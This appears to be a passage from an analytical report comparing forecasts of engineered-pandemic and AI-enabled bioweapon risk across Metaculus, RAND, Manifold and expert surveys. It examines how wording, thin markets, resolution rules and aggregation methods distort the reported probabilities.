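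*Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) stood at 24% in November 2025, with 161 forecasters. The title refers to infections, so an outbreak that made 100 people ill and killed none would count. The *Salmonella* attack in Oregon infected more than 700 people, but with an ordinary strain, so the forecast depends heavily on what "synthetic" means.

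In Metaculus' "Ragnarök" series, forecasters estimate what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. The forecast for "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms" was 27% in October 2024 and 22.8%, from 225 people, in November 2025. Because the forecast assumes a catastrophe, it must be multiplied by the chance of one to give the chance of a catastrophe caused by biotechnology. Using the 22.8% figure, the result is 2.3% if the chance of any catastrophe is 10%, and 0.23% if it is 1%. The forecast could also fall because forecasters became more worried about nuclear war or AI, even if they were no less worried about biology.

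Another question is whether an engineered pandemic will have infected a billion people by five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In November 2025, 54 forecasters gave it a 3% chance. A pandemic that began before AGI or had nothing to do with it would seem to count, so the question doesn't necessarily measure AI's contribution, despite its title. The end date also depends on when AGI arrives, so two people who agree on the annual risk could give very different answers because they expect AGI at different times.

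The 2020 question about crops and livestock had a forecast of 5%, and Metaculus resolved it as no. In a successor, Metaculus' *When will a biological attack against crops or livestock*, forecasters predict the date of an attack that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Few people are likely to die from a disease of wheat or cattle, so an attack would probably qualify through the damage it causes. In December 2024 the median date was August 2052, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2033 to 2076. Eleven months later the median was September 2045. The number of forecasters had risen only from 13 to 15, so the seven-year change could come from the two new forecasters rather than from news about agricultural terrorism.

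Some questions with "bioterrorist" in the title measure something else almost entirely. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will the US declare a new public health emergency* would resolve yes after either an infectious disease outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. Thirty-nine people gave it a 79% chance. It resolved yes, presumably because of a natural outbreak, so the successful forecast is not evidence that Metaculus can forecast bioterrorism.

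### The RAND crowd and the end of its platform

In early February 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering will cause a major epidemic in people, animals or plants before 2030. The forecast was about 9% when the question opened in February 2025. It fell to 5% two months later, rose to about 8% by October, and settled at 7% late in the year.

A forecast with a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without an event, because less time remains. The 5% forecast in April 2025 covered about 4.7 years, which implies a risk of 1.1% a year. The 7% forecast in February 2026 covered 3.9 years, or 1.8% a year. If both figures reflected forecasters' views at the time, their estimate of the annual risk had risen by about two-thirds. But some forecasters may have entered a number and never returned to update it. One entered 100% the day after the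 question opened and had not changed it two months later. Another entered 50% in June 2025 and, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had left it there for five months. In a simple average of 20 forecasts, one abandoned forecast of 100% would produce a crowd figure of 5% even if the other 19 were zero.

The written rationales are more informative than the crowd's number. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, the forecaster who thought the rule for plant diseases was vague ranked the deliberate release of a pandemic virus as the least likely way for the question to resolve yes. The forecaster argued that a weapon should have predictable effects and that a pandemic virus could also harm the attacker's own side. A lone attacker might ignore that problem, the forecaster thought, but would almost inevitably fail for lack of skill and materials. The forecaster expected most of the danger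 to come from laboratory accidents. If others in the crowd agreed, very little of the 7% reflects the risk of terrorism, and even less reflects the risk of terrorism by beginners taught by chatbots.

The argument about effects works better for armies and organised groups than for somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible. Still, readers can see the argument and dispute it, which they can't do with an unexplained median.

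The RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked questions that could resolve much sooner. To estimate how many people outside government could cause a pandemic, it asked about the number of skilled researchers entering virology and the resources of biotechnology start-ups. These are weak proxies for the first stages of Righetti's model, the number of people with the training and money to make a virus. For example, a start-up working on cancer drugs adds to investment totals without adding anyone who could make a virus. But the proxies come from records, and forecasters can learn from the results within a year or two.

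RAND's forecasting platform closed before its longest-running questions could resolve. RAND launched it in September 2024, aiming to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on US policy, according to *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). By August 2026 the initiative had ended and turned its site into a read-only archive, more than three years before the bioengineering question's deadline, so nobody can update the 7% forecast. The rules also made the initiative's team responsible for judging declarations about an outbreak's origin, so RAND would have to give someone else that job if an epidemic occurred in 2029.

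### Manifold's markets on AI and weapons

Manifold has more questions that mention AI directly. The table shows five of them, which covered CBRN threats or biology alone.

| Event | Deadline | Traders | Price | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can provide an end-to-end plan for producing bioweapons | End of 2026 | 20 | 64% | October 2025 |
| An AI system with significant CBRN risk exists | Start of 2027 | 4 | 75% | Before 2026 |
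| Anthropic reaches its fourth AI Safety Level | First half of 2028 | 5 | 50% | Mid-2025 or later |
| AI gives high-school-educated people significant uplift in creating CBRN threats | End of 2029 | 6 | 70% | 2025 or later |
| A pathogen designed by AI leads the World Health Organization to declare an emergency | July 2030 | 27 | 21% | May 2026 |

Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* tests a warning that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a US Senate subcommittee. He said that within two to three years AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" that stop more people from carrying out large biological attacks. The question resolves yes only if an AI system supplies the important details as well as a general plan. A private model that a company has tested only internally can count.

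A commenter, AdamK, pointed out that a company would probably never announce such a result. He expected a vaguer statement, perhaps that its latest models had a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help make bioweapons, and asked how the market would resolve in that case. The creator answered that such a statement would be too vague, but would lean towards yes if a company reported rigorous experiments showing "an expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism". The creator considered this roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's "High" rating for CBRN risk.

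This reply clarified the market in part but also made it less clear, because a model can reach those companies' thresholds by meaningfully helping people who have basic training, which is much less than supplying every missing piece. A trader who had read only the description might so have bet on a harder event than one who had also read the comments.

The companies then did almost exactly what AdamK had feared. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, according to Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*. In July OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating. These decisions look like a yes under the creator's comparison with company ratings, but neither company had reported the rigorous positive finding that the creator asked for in the same reply.

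Apparently nobody traded on the Manifold market between April and October 2025, although either announcement should have prompted some trading. The market showed the same 64% price, the same 20 traders and the same total of 7,800 mana traded in both months. The last trader therefore set the 64% before the announcements, so it doesn't reflect a crowd's judgement of them.

Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* has much more detailed criteria, and any one of five developments is enough for a yes:

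- one of several named bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, explicitly states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts
- a government-backed study or test demonstrates the effect among people with a high-school education
- a peer-reviewed study in a leading venue finds extensive evidence of uplift from at least two AI models, or one in a lesser venue does and another team replicates it
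- investigators or a court conclude that AI materially enabled an attempt by someone with no science education beyond school
- new AI regulations or export controls cite the danger from non-experts as a reason

Only two of these conditions mention a low level of education, although the title is about people who finished high school. A study of undergraduates might satisfy the third. The last depends on lawmakers' stated concerns, so a government could resolve the market by taking precautionary action. Having five conditions makes a high price easy to explain. If each had an independent 20% chance of being met, the probability of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, close to the market's 70%. Someone could accept those estimates and still doubt that AI will help beginners much in a laboratory.

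Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* is also broader than its title. The full question includes sophisticated cyberattacks and other severe harm, so it could resolve yes even if the model helped only hackers.

Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* instead tied its answer to a study like the early ones by OpenAI and RAND, in which some participants had a language model and others didn't. A plan that experts thought workable counted as access, even if nobody obtained a pathogen. This fits what such studies measure well, but the creator asked for "far easier" access without setting a numerical threshold.

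### Few traders and money tied up for years

A crowd's forecast is usually better than an individual's because people's errors partly cancel. A market with four or six traders gets little of that benefit. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) has only one forecaster, so it gets none, and it stays open until 2036.

Prices in thin markets can be inconsistent. In the market about Anthropic's fourth safety level, the price was 50% for a deadline in the first half of 2028 and 48% for one in the second half, although any model that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. A trader could profit by selling the first and buying the second, but she would make about two mana per pair of shares and might have to wait until 2028 to collect it.

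Long waits for resolution can keep prices inaccurate even in a busy market. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1% chance over the next four years, and she could earn 4% a year by putting her money elsewhere. A "no" share that pays 100 if the event doesn't happen has an expected payout of 99, which is worth about 85 today. She will therefore bet against the event only if a "yes" share costs more than 15. For the same reason, she will buy "yes" only below about 0.9. Between those prices, she won't trade, so a price of 10% on a rare event could persist for years even if every trader believed the true figure was 1%. Mana can't earn interest in a bank, but a Manifold trader who ties it up until 2030 can't use it in markets that resolve next month.

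Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen* may be an example. One commenter multiplied the chances that AI designs a pathogen, that the pathogen escapes from a laboratory and that it spreads far enough to cause an emergency. The result was 1% if AI had to work unaided and about 5% if people could help. The price was 21% both then and in May 2026. If the commenter was right that the risk was 5% or less, betting against it in May 2026 would have returned at least 20% on average. A 20% return spread over more than four years is less than 5% a year.

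The commenter's calculation leaves out a deliberate release, so it may be too low. The wording also allows for an emergency "of some sort", including one that the World Health Organization only implies. But only about 400 mana has ever been traded, so the price is weak evidence for the higher figure.

Forecasters on Metaculus and RAND don't have to tie up money, but both platforms sometimes stopped taking forecasts long before the deadline. The engineered-virus question was open for only a year, until June 2017, so the 32% could not change in the two and a half years before its deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) be used* (2025) covered use by states up to the end of 2030 but closed after three weeks. Metaculus's *Will there be a novel pathogen that kills over 25 million people* (2022) runs through 2031 but closed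 in January 2025, with 299 forecasters and a median of 5%. That 5% dates from before most of the advances in AI that this debate is about.

### Payoffs after a catastrophe

If an event would kill the trader or destroy the value of money, she has no selfish reason to bet that it will happen. Let p be her probability and λ the value of money to her after the event, relative to its value if the event doesn't happen. Ignoring the wait, the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell is

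q = λp / (λp + 1 − p).

If λ is 1, the price equals her probability. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would make money a fifth as useful, she will pay 2.2%. If the catastrophe would make money worthless, she will pay nothing, however likely she thinks it is.

This matters for "Ragnarök" questions but hardly at all for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which almost every trader would survive with a working bank account. Money might be more useful to someone who had lost a job in the epidemic. With λ at 2, a trader would pay 18% of the payout for a contract on an event she thought had a 10% chance, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The effect can raise or lower a price, and an outsider who doesn't know λ can't correct for it. Metaculus points have the same weakness in an extreme catastrophe, because few survivors would care about their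 leaderboard rank.

### Who decides the outcome

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally resolves it. The creator of the high-school market was willing to change the criteria if people thought that would improve the question. Such changes are helpful before anyone trades, but later they could change the value of shares that people already hold. In *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, if one system passes several thresholds at once, the creator will choose the one whose requirements they feel were "most impressively exceeded". One trader asked what counted as a known CBRN threat, arguing that existing models without safeguards could already help with an old chemical weapon.

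Only one answer can win the market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. The 17% on helping an undergraduate create a known CBRN threat was therefore the estimated chance that this threshold would be reached first, not the chance that a model would ever reach it.

A creator might also leave the site before a distant deadline. If that happened with the Manifold market on an AI-designed pathogen, which runs until July 2030, someone else would have to decide whether an emergency was "of some sort" and whether AI designed the pathogen.

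### What an open platform offers

AdamK's question also shows an advantage of public platforms. He found a weakness in the wording before the market resolved, and everyone could read the answer. Respondents to the Lugar survey had no such way to ask what "major" or "numerous" meant, and readers found the problem only afterwards. An organiser planning an expensive expert survey could first post draft questions on a platform and let users look for loopholes.

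Platform users can also change their forecasts in response to events, whereas the experts in the 2025 study answered once, shortly before o3 matched the virologists. Organisers could report how many people had updated in the last month alongside the crowd's forecast. That would have shown immediately that the 64% forecast on an end-to-end plan was out of date.

Platforms also publish records of their errors. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That accuracy is useful for elections, but for an event with an annual risk of 0.3%, a four-point error would be about 13 times the risk. A good record across thousands of ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a platform can distinguish a small risk of an epidemic from a tiny one.

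The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that US intelligence agencies use crowd forecasting to complement traditional analysis. It lists the RAND initiative among the groups that could build a new pilot programme, but that initiative has since closed. A government that wants a crowd's forecast for 2030 would therefore also have to pay for a platform that lasts until then.

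## Comparing the forecasts once their definitions are matched

The RAND crowd's 7% is 23 times the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but much of that gap arises because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative showed the 7% in December 2025, its question had about four years left. If the risk is steady, 7% over four years is about 1.8% a year, or six times the experts' annual figure.

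The table does the same for the other main forecasts. "If steady" marks a conversion that assumes the same risk every year. "If medians add" marks the sum of two questions' medians. A dash means the published summary gives no range of individual answers.

| Forecast and date | Event | Causes that count | Window | Median | Spread | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's specialists, 2004–05 | "Major" biological attack with "numerous" deaths | Terrorists | Five years | 10% | 0–89% (all answers) | 2.1% if steady |
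| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bioweapons kill over 100,000 | States and non-state actors, no accidents | To 2050 | 0.19 events | – | 0.67% if steady and if medians add |
| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | Same | Same | To 2050 | 0 events | – | 0 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | Anyone, accidents included | To 2030 | 0.25% | – | 0.04% if steady |
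| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | Same | Same | To 2030 | 1.22% | – | 0.18% if steady |
| 2025 study, experts, December 2024 to February 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | 0.3% | – | 0.3% |
| Same, if AI matches the top virologists | Same | Same | 2028 | 1.5% | – | 1.5% |
| Righetti, 2025 | Epidemic with over 10,000 excess deaths | Lone wolves | One year | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% (his own 90% range) | 0.15% |
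| Same, if AI passes both his thresholds | Same | Same | One year | 1.0% | 0.15–13% (his own 90% range) | 1.0% |
| Laboratory-trial survey, first round, August 2025 or later | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | 0.3% | 0.005–1% (middle half) | 0.3% |
| Same, three months later | Same | Same | 2028 | 0.2% | Narrower | 0.2% |
| RAND crowd, December 2025 | Pandemic, or major animal or plant epidemic, from an engineered organism | Anyone, accidents included | To 1 January 2030 | 7% | – | 1.8% if steady |

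The RAND figure and the experts' 0.3% may still be compatible. If engineered epidemics in people contribute 0.3 percentage points to RAND's 1.8%, the other 1.5 points would have to come from animals, plants and any qualifying human outbreaks with fewer than 100,000 deaths. The crowd may have believed this, but the organisers didn't ask for separate figures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also excluded unmodified pathogens, which the Institute's question includes, so neither event is a broader version of the other.

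The tournament's superforecasters, who have a reputation for low estimates, put the risk of large biological attacks at 0.67% a year. That is more than twice the 2025 experts' figure of 0.3%, even though it leaves out accidents. The 0.67% figure assumes that the risk is the same every year, which could explain the difference. A risk that rose in a straight line from under 0.1% in 2023 to about 1.3% in 2050 would also average 0.67%, but it would be about 0.3% in 2028.

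Righetti's 0.15% also looks compatible with the experts' 0.3%, but only if we ignore who is supposed to cause the epidemics. His figure covers only lone wolves, while the experts' covers every cause. His threshold is lower, but he gives a 90% range of 0.1 million to 10 million deaths per epidemic. If that range describes how epidemics differ from one another, about 95% of them would pass 100,000 deaths, and the matched figure is 0.14%, nearly half of the experts' total. The tournament's superforecasters, however, expected all non-state actors together to carry out only a fifth of the attacks on that scale. A fifth of 0.3% is 0.06%, less than half of Righetti's figure. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

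Williams lists several published estimates of the risk from biology, including a 1.01% chance of human extinction by 2100 from the tournament's biorisk experts and a 0.17% chance of losing more than 95% of the population from Metaculus in 2021. The Metaculus outcome includes every case of extinction, so its probability should be the higher of the two. It is six times lower, which the difference in definitions can't explain.

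### A baseline that did not move

The 2025 study is a good test of whether people follow their own conditional forecasts. Its median expert forecast 1.5% for 2028 if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, which OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people for the laboratory trial later that year, their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. At least three-quarters gave 1% or less.

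The difference in the event can't explain this, because the later survey's damages clause can only raise the probability.

The different mix of respondents could explain part of the gap. The later group included 30 superforecasters, and the generalists in the 2025 study had expected a rise to only 0.7%. But if the later respondents had answered as the earlier experts and generalists said they would, the combined median would have been between 0.7% and 1.5%. Chance also matters because the answers varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the median of the 77 respondents runs from 0.05% to 0.5%, which is still below 0.7%, although the 0.7% came from only 22 people.

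It is also possible that the later respondents did update, but we can't see it because nobody asked them for a forecast before April 2025. A less worried group might have said 0.06% then, multiplied that by five and arrived at 0.3%. The Institute's planned repeat survey of the original experts would be a better test.

Safeguards are a weaker explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to their leading models in mid-2025, but the experts' forecast of 0.4% with safeguards also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders, which US law did not require in July 2025, according to TIME. The 1.5% forecast should also have accounted for the safeguards the experts expected by 2028, so only better-than-expected safeguards could lower it.

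Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. This is plausible for the 17 virologists, since the virologists SecureBio interviewed did not use language models in their work, but less plausible for the 30 biosecurity experts. The organisers could have checked by asking one more question.

The remaining possibility is that conditional forecasts exaggerate how much people will change their forecasts. Someone who sees a baseline next to 13 scenarios may feel obliged to give different answers, and a milestone can look less alarming once it has passed without changing daily life. The later survey offers some evidence for this, because its respondents also moved less than their own conditional forecasts implied. Those forecasts, for a future trial, differed by 0.4 percentage points between a success rate of 25% and one of 5%. When respondents who had expected a rate of about 25% in the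 2025 trial learned that it was 5%, their median forecast fell by only 0.1 points. The comparison is imperfect because the conditional forecasts were about newer models.

This is probably a large part of the explanation, along with the change of respondents. The 1.5% is what the experts said they would believe, but nobody has yet shown that they came to believe it.

Even the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is uncertain, because the Institute gives two different first-round medians for the full group of 77 people. Its main text gives 0.3%. In a footnote, however, the Institute says that 0.3% was the median for the 65 people who answered both times, and that the median for all 77 was 0.2%, as shown in one of its charts. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the first-round median by as much as the trial's results did. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median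 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but eight of them did not change their forecasts.

### A factor of 200 between respondents

In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If every qualifying outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, a respondent at the bottom of that range would expect five deaths a year and one at the top would expect 1,000. Righetti's figures imply a value of $8.3 million per life, so a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth about $20 million a year under the lower forecast and $4 billion a year under the higher one.

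About half of the group gave an estimate below the median of 0.3%, and about half gave one above it. The group didn't necessarily agree on 0.3%, and perhaps no one in it thinks that number is right. If everyone in the top half had multiplied their estimate by ten, the median would hardly have moved, though the group would have become far more worried.

Other ways of combining the answers give quite different results. Suppose four people say 0.001%, 0.04%, 0.5% and 2%, which is roughly the pattern in the survey. The median is 0.27%. The ordinary average is 0.64%, because the 2% answer makes up most of the total. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.08%. An organiser could report any of the three as the group's forecast, and the highest is eight times the lowest.

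The spreads in the table also measure different things. Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4% describes one person's uncertainty, while the survey's range describes disagreement among forecasters. Forecasters who are all very unsure could still give the same best guess, and the survey would then show no spread.

The median also depends on which experts took part. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that the Institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 study and 46 (3%) completed it. The organisers had told people to expect five to 15 hours of work. Of the 80 experts in the 2022 tournament, 44% had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year. The post concludes that neither study should change anyone's mind very much.

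People who already worry about AI and biology seem more likely to spend 15 hours on a survey about it, though a low response rate doesn't prove bias. The post presents a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues as preferable. In that survey, 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part, and they were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones. The response rate is much better, but the post reports 13 people's levels of concern and no probabilities, so the result can't be compared with anything in the table.

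### "Five times more likely"

When the Institute published the 2025 study, TIME reported in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The article began with the claim that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) repeated that sentence in the 28 July print edition.

The ratio matches the experts' two figures, but those figures are forecasts for two versions of 2028. Nobody asked the experts to estimate the risk in 2024 or 2025, so the study contains no comparison with a year ago. The experts also answered before o3's result, so the conclusion that the risk had risen was a reporter's. Only the experts' forecasts show a fivefold rise, as the generalists' median nearly doubled.

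The headline also left out the words "human-caused". If natural epidemics with 100,000 deaths have a 4% annual chance, as in the earlier example, then a rise in the human-caused risk from 0.3% to 1.5% increases the total from about 4.3% to 5.5%. That makes epidemics of that size about 1.3 times as likely as before, rather than five times as likely.

TIME warned readers that rare events are hard to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI, but the shorter version in its *In the Loop* newsletter called the figures "the first hard numbers" and described the condition as AI that could reliably give advice on building a bioweapon. The condition the experts were given was a score on a test about failed virology experiments, which is much weaker. An accurate headline would have been that experts expected AI this good at virology to make a human-caused epidemic in 2028 about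 five times as likely.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This is a fivefold increase, like the institute's earlier result, but it doesn't confirm that result, because the event includes every way AI could cause such a catastrophe and the condition is about AI progress in general. The ratio also changes with the deadline. For a catastrophe by 2030, the panel's medians were 0.08% and 1%, a factor of more than 12.

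### Weighing science against pandemics

Clancy used the numbers more carefully when he asked whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics. He calls the 2022 tournament the gold standard for estimating that danger.

In his simplest version, a parent can pause science for a year, which delays the technology that would let small groups engineer deadly viruses. Let d be the extra chance of dying each year once that technology exists. The pause spares the child one year of that risk, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the pause is worth 2d lifetimes. The cost is a year of lost progress, which Clancy estimates would have improved the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides balance when

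2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d = 0.19%.

In his preferred full model, the break-even value of d is 0.12%. He derives an actual d of about 0.002% from the superforecasters' tournament forecasts and about 0.04% from the experts'. Both are below the break-even value, so he finds that science is worth the risk as long as it can't end civilisation.

Clancy's event matches the question the forecasters answered, since both concern engineered pathogens. But he needs average deaths and calculates them from medians. When answers are widely spread, the average can be well above the median. In the four-person example, it was 2.4 times as high. The superforecasters' figure would have to be 60 times higher to change his conclusion, so the conclusion is secure on their numbers. It is rather fragile on the experts' numbers, which would have to be only three times higher.

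Clancy's conclusion becomes more fragile once he includes extinction. He puts the experts' estimate of annual extinction risk at 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts imply that we should not speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Only seven biorisk experts completed the tournament's final survey on extinction, which is very little evidence for a decision about all of science, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. His figures also rest on a tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

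Righetti suggests that an AI system that passed both his thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he takes to be $100 billion in damage. His headline estimate of the extra deaths is equivalent to almost exactly $100 billion, his reviewers' medians to about $50 billion, and the rough estimate of his mean to more than $400 billion. Whether the system meets the definition therefore depends on whose forecast a company uses, and on whether it uses the median or the mean.
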